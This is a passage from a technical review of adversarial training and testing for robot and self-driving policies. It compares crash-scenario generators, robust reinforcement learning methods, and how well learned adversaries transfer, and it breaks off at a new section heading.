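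The ADV-0 experiments cast doubt on how general this pattern is. The results are averages over six learning algorithms, with five training runs each. On CAT's scenarios, CAT-trained policies crashed in 31.3% of episodes and ADV-0-trained ones in 27.1%. On the rule-based scenarios, CAT-trained policies crashed in 26.1% of episodes and policies trained on those scenarios in 27.9%. Training on a generator's scenarios therefore does not reliably give the lowest crash rate on them. The comparison included no SAGE-trained policies, so it doesn't show which of SAGE and ADV-0 is the better training method.

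ADV-0 also tests policies on real scenes from Waymo recordings that contain dangerous or unusual events, such as vehicles less than 0.4 seconds from a collision. When other traffic in these scenes could react, policies trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63% of cases, compared with 74% for policies trained against the rule-based adversary, 83% for those trained with CAT and 90% for those trained on recorded traffic alone. This is stronger evidence for ADV-0 than any test on generated attacks, but near misses here exclude collisions, so a low rate is reassuring only if collisions are also rare.

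### How much of the training should be adversarial

Even realistic attacks are far more common in adversarial training than on the road. *RiskStage* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) varied the share of such attacks in the training data for three models that plan a car's path from camera images. Its system reconstructs a recorded street scene in 3D, inserts another vehicle and renders what the car's six cameras would have recorded. The system keeps a scenario only if the inserted vehicle would hit the car if the car followed its recorded path, and if the system can find a way for the car to avoid the collision. The models learn by imitating safe paths that the system selects.

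The team tested the models in two ways. The open-loop test checks whether a planned three-second path would hit anything, without letting the model drive. In the closed-loop test, the model drives through a reconstructed scene and gets a score from 0 to 1 that combines progress, safety and comfort. The collision column below shows the average across the three models.

| Adversarial share | Open-loop collisions, adversarial scenes | UniAD, closed-loop score | VAD, closed-loop score | DiffusionDrive, closed-loop score |
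| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 19.9% | 0.331 | 0.185 | 0.297 |
| 25% | 18.5% | 0.413 | 0.221 | 0.306 |
| 50% | 18.6% | 0.377 | 0.245 | 0.348 |
| 75% | 18.0% | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.295 |
| 100% | 17.7% | 0.304 | 0.214 | 0.295 |

With the 100% mix, all three models had their fewest open-loop collisions on adversarial scenes. In closed-loop driving, UniAD did best with the 25% mix and the other two with the 50% mix, so relying on the open-loop test would have meant choosing the wrong mix for all three.

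The difference is more likely to come from the training examples than from the use of ordinary scenes in the closed-loop test. On ordinary scenes in the open-loop test, the 100% mix also produced fewer collisions than the 0% mix for all three models. The training examples always start from the car's recorded position, so a model learns to begin an evasive manoeuvre but never sees the view from partway through one, which it will meet when it drives.

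The evidence for any particular mix is weak, because the closed-loop test had only ten scenes and the team trained each model once per mix. The percentages also overstate the share of adversarial scenes. RiskStage produced attacks for only 549 of the 700 training scenes and used ordinary scenes for the rest, so the 100% mix was about 78% adversarial and the 50% mix about 39%.

Xie and colleagues also ran the open-loop test on scenarios from two other generators, Challenger and SafeMVDrive. On both, the 100% mix lowered the collision rate of all three models by 0.1 to 4 percentage points compared with the 0% mix. Training on RiskStage's attacks therefore helped slightly in scenarios that RiskStage did not generate.

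### Rare events missing from the data

Keeping an adversary close to real data can exclude the events a robot most needs to practise. Stoler and colleagues point out in *RCG* that ordinary driving datasets lack much of what happens in real crashes, such as a driver failing to notice a hazard or swerving too late. A traffic model trained on those datasets will rarely generate such behaviour.

RCG (Real-world Crash Grounding) draws on surveillance footage instead. The team selected roughly 144 crash scenes from about 1,000 videos and used vision software to estimate the paths of 385 road users. A neural network, trained first on Waymo recordings and then on these crashes, learned to group safe and unsafe behaviour separately. To choose an attack, RCG takes the six proposed paths that come closest to the robot and picks the one most similar to known unsafe behaviour.

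Replacing CAT's selection rule with this one raised the robot's average success over seven tests from 36.8% to 40.4%. The same change to SEAL raised it from 39.8% to 42.8%. The crash footage seems to matter, because without it the modified SEAL averaged 38.4%, slightly worse than the original. On the hard recorded scenes, success rose from 29.5% to 33.2% for CAT but stayed at 36.5% for SEAL.

RCG changes only how the program chooses among the 32 proposed paths. The paths still come from a model of ordinary traffic, so if none of them resembles a real crash, RCG cannot create one that does. The team also left out unavoidable crashes and footage too poor to analyse, which may have removed some of the worst conditions.

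*Adv-BMT* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this dependence on proposed paths by starting with the crash. The program chooses the time, angle and speed of a collision, then runs a traffic model backwards to work out how the other vehicle could have got there. It rejects paths with implausibly sharp turns or almost no movement. The traffic model needs no crash data. In a test on 500 Waymo scenes, the method produced a collision every time, compared with 47% for CAT. Training on Adv-BMT's scenarios reduced the robot's collisions by 20% compared with earlier work. But its vehicles also hit other traffic more often than CAT's did (39% compared with 27%), so the wider range of crashes came with some loss of realism.

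Some methods exclude rare events by design. SAGE favours paths that stay within the limits of the road, which prevents absurd paths, such as driving through a building. This also discourages the adversary from crossing a solid line, which real drivers sometimes do.

ADV-0 comes with a theoretical guarantee for real traffic, but it rests on a similar restriction:

real return ≥ return against the adversary − [ γ√2 / (1 − γ) ] × V × √D

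V is the highest return the robot can expect from any state, and D measures how far the adversary's behaviour departs from the original traffic model. The bound is too loose to be useful, because with a typical discount factor γ of 0.99 and a small departure of D = 0.01, it subtracts 14 times V.

The proof also assumes that real traffic stays close to the traffic model. If the model gives an event zero probability, so does ADV-0's formula, however much harm the event would do. The developer then has to add such events another way, for example by writing rules, as TerraZero does for crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians.

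## The objection that adversarial training makes robots worse

Adversarial training can make a robot somewhat worse at its ordinary task, as Dong and colleagues found with RAP on Walker2d. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) argued that this loss outweighs the benefit, and supported their argument with tests on a real robot.

The four-wheeled robot follows a person from about one metre away. One neural network uses camera images to recognise the hand gestures that switch following on and off. A second takes 541 distance readings from a laser scanner and selects one of seven movements, such as "forward" or "stay". Both networks learned from labelled examples rather than through trial and reward.

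### Safety domains

In the usual form of adversarial training for such networks, an attacker alters each training example slightly, and the network learns to give the correct answer anyway. Lechner and colleagues generalised this to what they call safety-domain training:

min over θ of [ average of L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ × average of ( max over x in Dⱼ of L(zⱼ, f(x)) ) ]

Here f is the network, θ its parameters and L its error. The first average covers the ordinary training examples, where yᵢ is the correct answer to input xᵢ. The second covers the safety domains. Each domain Dⱼ is a set of inputs that all require the same kind of answer, zⱼ, and the network's score depends on its worst error in the set. The weight λ sets how much the domains count. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case in which each domain is a tiny region around one training example.

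For the follower robot, a domain might contain every laser scan that shows something within 20 cm, and the required output would be any movement except forward.

### Three kinds of error

Lechner and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a robot's network can go wrong:

- A transient error affects a single input, while the network handles all nearby inputs correctly. The robot might misread one camera frame.
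- A systematic error affects every input, as when a robot always steers slightly to the left.
- A conditional error affects one set of circumstances. The robot might drive well except in narrow passages.

Their theorem concerns conditional errors. Training continues until the worst error in every safety domain is below a threshold δ, so the average error inside the domains is also below δ. The theorem assumes that the task is hard enough to keep the error on ordinary examples above δ. The network therefore makes larger errors outside the domains than inside them.

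This conclusion nearly restates the assumption, and it involves no comparison with a normally trained network. A second argument includes one. If safety-domain training makes the network worse at some input than normal training would, and distant inputs don't affect each other, then a nearby domain must be the cause. The new errors should therefore cluster just outside the domains' edges. For example, a robot that has learned never to advance on an object 20 cm away may also refuse to advance when the object is 30 cm away and it has room to move.

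The other two kinds, transient and systematic errors, are extreme cases. Adversarial training scatters tiny domains across all the data, so the errors around them are also scattered and appear transient. An error is systematic when it affects all circumstances. The robot tests produced only transient and conditional errors.

### The robot tests

The team trained the laser network at four levels of strictness and ran each version through seven scenarios.

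| Level | Scans in which the robot must not go forward | Accuracy on new scans | Scenarios passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No rule | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| 1 | Three neighbouring readings under 20 cm, the rest up to 3 m | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| 2 | One reading under 20 cm, the rest up to 3 m | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | One reading under 20 cm, the rest up to 4 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The level 1 network failed to get around boxes and through a narrow hallway, and the level 2 network also failed at a gate. All these failures happened while the robot was moving forward, which fits the prediction about the edges of the domains.

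For the gesture network, the attacker could change each pixel by up to one or two steps out of 256, which people cannot see. Over seven scenarios, the normally trained network made two errors that switched the robot on or off. The network trained against one-step changes also made two, and the one trained against two-step changes made 18, spread across all the scenarios.

The robot with the normally trained laser network worked best, but an attacker could make it crash. The team constructed a scan that made the network choose "forward" with a large object 10 cm ahead. The level 1 to 3 networks are provably immune to this.

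The evidence is thin, with one pass-or-fail result per network and scenario. Some of the loss may also come from the method for guaranteeing safety. It calculates an upper limit on the worst error, which can be well above the true value, so training may have made the networks more cautious than the rules required.

### The follow-up

A year later, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, checked whether newer techniques made adversarial training worthwhile for robots. They tested 456 models on three tasks, using larger networks, vision transformers (a newer type of vision network) and improved training methods. They concluded that it was still not worthwhile. The new techniques recovered a few percentage points, but the loss from adversarial training was about ten times larger.

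The driving task is the most relevant to new environments. The networks learned to steer from summer and winter recordings, then drove in a simulator built from real footage. Most normally trained networks completed all 200 test runs in summer and winter conditions without leaving the road, but none of those trained against the stronger attacks could drive safely in the same conditions. Adversarial training, which alters the pixels of the training images, also made every type of network drive worse in autumn and at night, which were absent from the training recordings.

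The gesture task gave a less one-sided result. The largest vision transformer recognised 88.9% of gestures in newly collected images when trained with strong attacks and the best of the new methods, compared with 85.9% after normal training. Adversarial training also raised its accuracy under attack from 20.8% to 89.7%. A smaller, normally trained network was still the most accurate on the new images, at 94.1%, but it had almost no resistance to attacks. Lechner and colleagues suggest that combining several such techniques may eventually close the gap.

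### Altered readings and altered situations

Both studies altered the robot's sensor readings and left the world unchanged. Most of the adversaries described so far instead push the robot, move a wall or steer another car into its path.

Robots learn different things from the two kinds of training. If an attacker changes a few pixels, the correct action stays the same, so the robot learns to ignore small differences in its input, including some that may be useful, such as a faint shadow at the edge of the road. If another car cuts in, the correct action changes, and the robot has to learn to respond. Evidence that the first kind of training harms a robot is therefore weak evidence against the second, and success with either is equally weak support for the other.

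*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 methods under 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance, including changes to sensor readings, motor commands and physics. On average, the robust methods did better than standard ones, though both got much worse as the disturbances grew. The type of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do well. A developer therefore can't assume that a method designed for slippery floors will work best on them.

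The trade-off with sensor attacks also appears in reinforcement learning. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, introduce a method called Advis, which estimates the damage an attack would do without training an adversary:

1. The robot practises normally, and the program records its episodes.
2. For each recorded sensor reading, the program calculates how far an attack of a given size could shift the policy's output.
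3. It assumes that the attack would make good actions as unlikely, and bad actions as likely, as those limits allow.
4. It gives each episode a weight equal to its probability under attack divided by its normal probability. If an attack would make the first action half as likely and the second 0.8 times as likely, a two-step episode gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.
5. The weighted average of the returns estimates performance under attack, and training improves this estimate along with normal performance.

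Andam and colleagues tested each policy against 2,328 trained attackers. Advis had the best worst-case score on all three simulated bodies, but often a lower normal score. On Walker2d, it scored 4,627 without an attack and 2,155 under the worst one. WocaR-RL, an earlier robust method, fell from 6,403 to 185. On Hopper, Advis fell from 2,600 to 1,569, and SA-Reg, another earlier method, fell from 3,555 to 1,129. All the policies in this comparison had some form of robust training, so the scores don't show the full loss in normal performance from such training.

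### When caution pays

The sceptics' objection applies to any policy trained to handle disturbances, not just sensor attacks. Such a policy may be slower or less accurate, with no benefit if the disturbances never occur.

Suppose a walking robot can take long or short strides, and that a shove makes it fall if its strides are long. The strides earn these rewards:

| Gait | No shove | Shove |
| --- | --- | --- |
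| Long strides | 10 | −20 |
| Short strides | 7 | 4 |

If a shove comes in a fraction q of episodes, the average rewards are

long strides: 10(1 − q) − 20q = 10 − 30q

short strides: 7(1 − q) + 4q = 7 − 3q

The two are equal when 27q = 3, so short strides become better once q exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. More generally, caution pays when

q > c / (c + b)

where c is what caution costs in calm conditions (here 3) and b is what it gains in disturbed ones (here 24).

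Minimax training can make a robot better in one place and worse in another. It selects short strides whatever the value of q, because their worst result is 4, compared with −20 for long strides. In a warehouse where shoves happen in 1% of episodes, the robot therefore averages 6.97, which is 28% less than the 9.70 it would average with long strides. On a crowded pavement where shoves happen in 20% of episodes, it averages 6.4, compared with 4 for long strides.

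Domain randomisation can also cause over-caution, since including a shove in a quarter of episodes would favour short strides. A robot that can see a shove coming could take long strides until someone approaches, then switch to short ones. It would earn 10 − 6q, which is more than either fixed gait earns. Over-caution is most likely when disturbances come without warning, or when they are so constant in training that the robot never learns how to behave in calm conditions.

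### Limiting how pessimistic training can be

One reply to the sceptics is to let the adversary make disturbances more common, but only up to a limit. Kim and Sreenath, whose drone experiments appeared earlier, do this with a method called RAPO (Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization), published in April 2026. The limit, ε, applies to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the true chance of a shove is q, the adversary may raise it to q′ as long as

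q′ ln(q′/q) + (1 − q′) ln((1 − q′)/(1 − q)) ≤ ε

With q = 1% and ε = 0.05, the adversary can raise the chance to about 5.5%. This is below the 11% threshold, so the robot keeps its long strides. With ε = 0.3, the adversary can raise the chance to about 16%, and short strides become the better choice. The switch happens at ε ≈ 0.17.

A real robot has far more than two possible outcomes at each step, and searching through all the permitted probabilities would be impractical. RAPO solves an equivalent problem, known as the dual, which has only one unknown:

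worst permitted average = max over η > 0 of [ −(1/η) ln E[exp(−ηV)] − ε/η ]

V is the return the robot can expect after the next step, and E is the average over the simulator's normal probabilities. The number η, which Kim and Sreenath call a temperature, controls how pessimistic the calculation is. When η is near zero, all outcomes keep their normal weight, and as η rises, bad outcomes count for more. A small neural network predicts a suitable η for each state and action, because calculating it exactly every time would be slow.

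RAPO also trains in a group of simulators with different physical properties and, as mentioned earlier, gives extra weight to those where the policy does badly. Simulator k gets a weight proportional to

ρₖ exp(−βhₖ)

where ρₖ is its original weight and hₖ measures how well the current policy does there. A second limit on the divergence determines β.

Kim and Sreenath report performance under both normal and changed conditions. The table shows how far the drone's payload strayed from its planned path, in centimetres. The changed conditions are the doubled payload, cable length and disturbances described earlier. EPOpt is an older method that trains on the worst fraction of randomly drawn simulators.

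| Training | Normal conditions | Changed conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No adversary or randomisation | 7.5 | 18.2 |
| Domain randomisation | 7.8 | 14.6 |
| RARL | 8.4 | 15.2 |
| EPOpt | 9.1 | 13.9 |
| RAPO | 7.6 | 9.4 |

RARL and EPOpt are less accurate than ordinary training in normal conditions, as sceptics predict. RAPO is practically as accurate as ordinary training in those conditions and much more accurate in changed ones. The errors exclude episodes that ended in a crash, which makes methods that crashed often look more accurate than they are, so RAPO's real advantage is probably larger.

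The theory is weaker evidence against this objection than the experiment. Kim and Sreenath prove that the gap between a policy's normal and worst-case returns grows at most in proportion to √ε. But this bound compares one policy in two conditions, so it doesn't limit how much worse a RAPO policy could be than an ordinary one in normal conditions. RAPO also needs more computation per training step and has been tested only in simulation.

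### Attacking only at weak moments

Another reply is to attack less often. Zhang, Cao and colleagues, in *Keep on Going* (2026), trained a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, against an adversary that can alter both its sensor readings and its motor commands. At each time step the adversary also decides whether to attack at all, and it maximises

E[ sum of attack rewards ] − λ × (number of attacks)

The penalty λ discourages attacks, so the adversary learns to save them for moments when the robot is vulnerable. For example, when the simulated robot walked from flat ground to stairs, the adversary waited until the robot was about to step up, then made it fall with a few attacks.

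*Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (2025), an earlier version of the work, explains why constant attacks make a robot over-cautious. The attacks change the robot's experience so much that it can detect them, and it starts to move defensively all the time. They also waste effort on moments when the robot is stable and leave its real weaknesses in place.

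Simulations without disturbances support this explanation. Policies trained under constant attack did worse than those trained with domain randomisation, and their performance fell quickly as the training attacks became stronger. Selective attacks caused a slower decline, but the penalty needs tuning. In the whole-body control task, performance improved as λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1, then fell as λ rose further and attacks became too rare for the policy to learn much from them.

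Zhang and colleagues also report that, in simulations without disturbances, the walking policy trained with selective attacks missed its target speed by 0.19 metres per second on average, compared with 0.25 for the one trained with domain randomisation. The comparison doesn't include a policy trained with neither method, so adversarial training may still reduce performance somewhat relative to ordinary training.

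On the real robot, the team ran 50 trials per policy on each terrain:

| Terrain | Domain randomisation | Selective attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slopes | 54% | 90% |
| Stairs | 47% | 84% |
| Gravel | 71% | 93% |
| Sand | 73% | 90% |
| Grass | 82% | 95% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the rise in average success rate from 65.4% to 90.4% as a 40% improvement. The increase is 25 percentage points, or 38% in relative terms. In a separate test with a two-minute dance, the policy trained with domain randomisation lost its balance after 65 seconds, while the one trained with selective attacks finished.

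These large gains on hardware count against any general claim that adversarial training makes robots worse. They are weaker evidence for selective attacks, because the team did not run the constantly attacked policy on the real robot. The selective method also further trains a policy that can already walk, so extra practice may explain part of the gain. Finally, the adversary altered sensor readings and motor commands together. Only the altered commands physically throw the robot off balance, and the experiment doesn't show which kind of attack prepared it for rough ground.

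Robot arms can also improve in both normal and disturbed conditions, at least when trained without a learned adversary. *RePO-VLA* (2026) describes a system that learns from examples of recovering after something goes wrong. The team tested it on vegetable preparation, towel folding, desk tidying and pouring. In the disturbed trials, a person interfered once, for example by moving an object or making it slip. With four times the original amount of recovery data, average success was 45 percentage points higher than the baseline model's in normal trials and 55 points higher in disturbed ones. Each task had only ten trials per condition. The baseline also had less training data, so some of the improvement may come from the extra examples rather than their focus on recovery.

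## Do learned adversaries work in new places and against new robots?

Reusing an adversary from an earlier training run could save a developer from searching for failures from scratch whenever the robot or its surroundings change.

A recorded attack is hard to reuse because it is a fixed list of movements. Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues illustrate this in *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents* (2019) with a grid game in which an adversary tries to catch a robot that always moves away from it. In one game, the adversary traps the robot in the top left corner by moving up three times and left twice. Those five moves will probably fail if the robot starts somewhere else or moves two squares at a time.

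A learned adversary is a policy that chooses each move after observing where both players are, so it can adjust when the robot behaves differently. It may therefore work in new places and against new robots, but it may also choose badly in situations unlike those it trained on.

### An adversary that follows rules

An adversary without limits finds failures that reveal nothing about the robot. On the grid, it could jump onto the robot's square. Qin and colleagues therefore give the adversary a ranked list of rules, written in a formal language called signal temporal logic. They write the robot's requirements, such as staying at least 4.7 metres from the car ahead, in the same language. A program can then calculate how far a run breaks a requirement. If the distance falls to 3.7 metres, the violation is 1.

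The adversary receives no reward until the episode ends, and the final reward depends on how it behaved:

- If it followed all its rules, its reward is the amount by which the robot broke its own requirement.
- If it broke any rules, it pays a fixed penalty for the most important one it broke and for every rule ranked below that one.

With three rules, breaking the most important one incurs three penalties, while breaking only the least important incurs one. The adversary therefore can't gain by breaking an important rule to keep a minor one.

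In one driving test, the adversary drove ahead of the robot's car towards a yellow light and was not allowed to run a red light itself. It learned to cross on yellow, and the robot's car followed, braked too late and was still in the junction when the light turned red. After 247 training episodes, the adversary caused this failure about 64% of the time.

### Guarantees for new starting positions and similar robots

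Qin and colleagues prove three theorems about reuse, which rely on the adversary's value function V. V gives the adversary's expected discounted reward from each starting state. The only reward comes at the final step T, so if the adversary follows its rules from a given start, the value of that start is γᵀ times the final violation, where γ is the discount factor.

Suppose an adversary with a perfect value function makes the robot break its requirement by τ from one starting state. If the value of another starting state differs by less than δ, and δ is small enough, the adversary also follows its rules from there and causes a violation of at least

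τ − δ/γᵀ

The violation can therefore shrink by at most δ/γᵀ. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, this limit depends heavily on the length of the episode:

T = 100: 0.1 / 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.27

T = 500: 0.1 / 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 15

A car can break a 4.7-metre distance requirement by at most 4.7 metres, so a guarantee that allows the violation to shrink by 15 metres is worthless. To keep the limit at 0.27 when T = 500, the two values would have to differ by less than about 0.002. A cruise-control test with long episodes used a δ of 0.0000065.

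The guarantee is also limited because it applies to states with similar values, not to states that are physically close. If the value function is perfect, the value of a new start determines how large the violation will be. In practice, the theorem provides a way to predict which starts the adversary will succeed from without simulating them. Qin and colleagues tested this on a 10×10 grid, beginning with five starts from which the adversary had caught the robot. The adversary succeeded from 97% of other starts whose learned values differed from these by less than 1, and from all of those that differed by less than 0.01.

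Another theorem allows for an imperfect value function. If its error is at most α and the learned values of the two starts differ by at most β, the violation can shrink by up to (2α + β)/γᵀ. In deep reinforcement learning, α is usually unknown, so a developer can't calculate this limit. In the cruise-control test, some successful starts had no successful neighbours with similar values, perhaps because training had stopped too early.

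The remaining theorem covers a changed robot. It requires that the old and new systems can match each other's moves closely enough that their states never differ by more than ε. If ε is smaller than τ, the adversary still succeeds. For example, suppose the adversary brought two cars 1 metre too close together. If new brakes never change the gap by more than half a metre, the car with the new brakes will also break the requirement.

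To test this, the team divided each grid square into smaller ones. The robot could use the smaller squares, while the adversary still chose its moves from the original grid. The adversary succeeded from 89% of starts at one level of division and 78% at a finer level.

None of the three theorems covers a new map, because they compare states within one system or between two closely matched systems. A larger grid or a different street contains places with no counterpart in training.

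### From a small grid to a larger one

Qin and colleagues tested a learned adversary on new maps. They trained it on a 4×4 grid against a robot that moved two squares at a time, then ran it from every possible pair of starting positions on grids of other sizes and compared it with an adversary that moved at random.

| Grid | Starts tested | Learned adversary succeeds | Random adversary succeeds |
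| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2×2 | 12 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 4×4 (training) | 240 | 67.9% | 2.9% |
| 5×5 | 600 | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| 10×10 | 9,900 | 9.3% | 0.3% |

The adversary did as well on the 5×5 grid as on its training grid, but on the 10×10 grid it failed from nine starts in ten. Qin and colleagues still count the 10×10 result as a success because the adversary did far better than the random one. However, a group of ten random adversaries averaged 9.8% on the training grid, so the one in the table may have been unusually weak, which makes the comparison uncertain.

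Whether 9.3% counts as generalisation depends on what the tester needs. The adversary finds 917 examples of robot failure on the larger grid without retraining, which is useful to a tester looking for such examples. But the adversary usually fails on that grid, so a robot's escape is weak evidence that the robot is safe.

The larger grid may simply be harder, so the fall from 70.3% to 9.3% doesn't measure how much skill the adversary lost. The team did not report how often an adversary trained on the 10×10 grid would succeed from the same 9,900 starts. The adversary also had to succeed within a time limit, which the team did not specify. The players start an average of 2.7 squares apart on the 4×4 grid, 3.3 on the 5×5 grid and 6.7 on the 10×10 grid, counting horizontal and vertical steps. If the limit was the same on every grid, the adversary may not have had time to reach the robot from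 some of the more distant starts. But the average distance only doubles from the 5×5 grid to the 10×10 grid, so the limit could explain most of the fall only if it was very short.

A test with faster and slower robots is similarly hard to interpret. On the 4×4 grid, the adversary succeeded from between 68% and 73% of starts, whether the robot moved one, two, three or four squares at a time. A four-square step always leads off this grid, so the extra speed may not have helped the robot escape.

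The adversary's inputs are another possible cause. They appear to be grid coordinates, and most of those on the 10×10 grid never occurred in training. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Policy Generalization*, found that the choice of inputs matters in a similar game. They trained a team of two pursuers on 76 generated maps, against evaders that followed strategies calculated by an exact algorithm. They then tested the pursuers zero-shot on ten other maps, with 500 games on each.

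The pursuers caught the evader in every game on a 10×10 grid, 97% of games on a map of the area around the Eiffel Tower, and 60% on a map of the Bund, the Shanghai waterfront. Their inputs were shortest-path distances from each point on the map to each player. Replacing these distances with coordinates sharply reduced performance on new maps. Distances mean the same thing on any map, unlike a pair of coordinates, which can be a corridor on one map and a dead end on another.

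Lu and colleagues' pursuers probably had enough time to win the games they lost. The limit was 128 steps, and pursuers that followed the exact strategy needed an average of 12 to 28, depending on the map. The learned pursuers' perfect score on the 10×10 grid is weak evidence of skill, because pursuers that took the shortest path to the evader also won every game there. On the map of the Bund, that simple rule won only 13% of games, so the learned pursuers had learned a skill that carried over to new maps. However, they always knew where the evader was, and a robot in a real building might not.

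### Avoidable collisions on other roads

On the road, causing a crash is not enough, because a crash that no driver could have avoided is not evidence of a fault in the robot. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, introduced a system called CARS that checks for this. It works as follows:

1. At every time step, a classifier scores the surrounding vehicles by how much of a threat they could pose. A vehicle becomes the adversary once it has had the highest score for five steps in a row.
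2. A generative model trained on recorded driving controls the adversary. Reinforcement learning has adjusted the model to approach the robot's car and hit it.
3. After a collision, the program replays the adversary's path with a model of a careful and competent driver in place of the robot. If this driver avoids the crash, the collision counts as avoidable.

The main driver model follows a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. It waits 0.75 seconds before braking at up to 6 metres per second squared, and it never steers. As a check, the team repeated the analysis with a Japanese model of a careful driver and with RSS (Responsibility-Sensitive Safety), a set of formal rules for safe distances.

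The adversary trained against a single planner, the policy that drives the robot's car. The training data came from nuScenes, a collection of city driving recorded in Boston and Singapore. Xiao and colleagues then changed the planner or the roads without retraining the adversary. The table shows the share of collisions each driver model would have avoided, and the number the UN model would have avoided.

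| Test | UN model | Japanese model | RSS | Avoidable collisions, UN model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nuScenes, training planner | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 362 |
| nuScenes, simpler version of that planner | 87.8% | 80.0% | 96.7% | 158 |
| nuScenes, planner of a different design | 86.0% | 80.0% | 92.4% | 271 |
| Chinese highways | 76.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% | 359 |
| German roundabout | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% | 533 |

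These percentages are the share of collisions that were avoidable, not how often the adversary caused one. The 88.7%, for example, is 362 of 408 collisions. Dividing the avoidable counts by their shares gives about 180 collisions in total for the simpler planner and about 930 at the roundabout. If the two diffusion-based planners in the first two rows drove in the same scenes, the adversary caused fewer than half as many collisions with the simpler one, even though the avoidable share hardly changed. The steady share therefore shows that the adversary's collisions with a new planner were still mostly avoidable, but not that it was equally effective.

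The driver model probably contributes to the low share at the roundabout. Vehicles there approach from the side on curved paths, so steering might be the only way to avoid some of them. The UN model also brakes only if several conditions hold, including that the other vehicle is ahead and moving more slowly. If a faster car enters from the side, the model keeps its original speed and the crash counts as unavoidable.

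Xiao and colleagues prove that the reported share of avoidable crashes is a lower bound. If the UN model avoids a crash by braking, the crash was avoidable, but a crash it fails to avoid may still be avoidable by steering. The true share at the roundabout could therefore be as high as on nuScenes. All three models gave lower shares at the roundabout, but they all rely on braking alone, so they could all be missing crashes there that steering would avoid.

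Some of the fall may still be real. The share of avoidable collisions that would have taken near-emergency braking to avoid rose from 7.2% on nuScenes to 15.8% at the roundabout. The adversary also exceeded the limits for physically plausible driving in 2.3% of time steps, compared with 0.04% on nuScenes, so it seems to have handled the unfamiliar road less well.

A driver model that can steer would help to separate these causes. *OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a crash could be avoided by simulating up to 1,316 manoeuvres that combine changes of speed and direction. Like the expert driver in AlignADV, its program is given the other road user's movements in advance, so it may count too many crashes as avoidable. Even so, running it on the roundabout collisions would show how many a driver could have avoided only by steering.

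The replay also turns a reactive adversary back into a recorded attack. If the careful driver brakes early, a vehicle behind it may run into it because the recording doesn't slow down. *AETHER* (2026) gives an idea of the size of this effect in traffic without an adversary. It compares 656 pairs of runs, using four driving models, in which the other vehicles either replayed recordings or reacted to the tested car. Collisions that were not the tested car's fault were lower by 28 per 100 runs with reactive traffic. In replayed traffic, 98% of these collisions were rear-end crashes. A similar effect in CARS would make some avoidable collisions look unavoidable. However, an adversary that could react to the careful driver might find another way to hit it.

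### Swapping adversaries between robots

Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested adversaries on robots the adversaries had not trained with. In their simulation, a robot carries two boxes to a cart while a person walks around on the other side of a road that neither can cross. The person can influence the robot only by being visible. The robot earns up to 6 points, minus a small penalty for each time step.

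Researchers trained five robots that differed only in their random seeds, alongside a person who moved at random. They then trained three adversarial people against each robot. Some learned to loiter near the edge of the map, which made the robot freeze.

This trick also worked on other robots, though the damage varied. One adversary trained against the fourth robot lowered the third robot's average score by 6.05 points, to below zero. It also harmed the second robot more than an adversary trained against that robot did.

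The cause was probably that all five robots had rarely or never observed anyone near the edge during training, because the person they trained with picked a new random direction at every step and so covered little ground. Lim and Soh then trained robots with a person who kept to each direction for 5 to 15 steps and covered much more of the area. Those robots averaged at least 5.27 points against every adversary. The original robots also shared a learning algorithm and network design, so the experiment is only weak evidence that an adversary would work on a robot from another developer.

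The driving policies in Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Evaluation as Evolution*, differ much more from one another. One follows lanes using fixed rules, another is the Intelligent Driver Model, and the third, BITS, is partly learned. The attack has four steps:

1. The program simulates the scene with the policy under test and ordinary traffic.
2. It finds the vehicles most often involved in near-conflicts.
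3. A language model rules out implausible attackers, such as parked cars that aren't in the way.
4. The program steers a generative traffic model towards a collision, with a penalty for unrealistic movement.

The attacks caused collisions in 51.4% of runs with each of the lane-following policy and the Intelligent Driver Model, and in 25.7% of runs with BITS. The lane-following policy was hit mostly from the side, while the Intelligent Driver Model had similar numbers of front, side and rear collisions. BITS crashed much harder, at an average relative speed of 19.7 metres per second, compared with about 2 for the other policies. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of 1/35, which suggests about 35 runs per policy, so the differences in crash type may be partly due to chance.

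Guo and colleagues also ran the method on nuPlan without retraining its models. It caused collisions in 78.6% of runs, compared with 60.3% on nuScenes. The collision rate for the only other method they tested on both datasets also rose, from 37.1% on nuScenes to 57.1% on nuPlan, so nuPlan's scenes may simply be easier to attack.

These results are evidence that the search method can be reused, but not that a trained adversary can be. The program runs a new search for every scene and every driving policy, which lets it find side collisions with one policy and high-speed crashes with another. CARS keeps the same trained adversary and changes only which vehicle it controls. A new search can adapt to the weaknesses of a new robot, but each search requires more computation.

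### What makes an adversary portable

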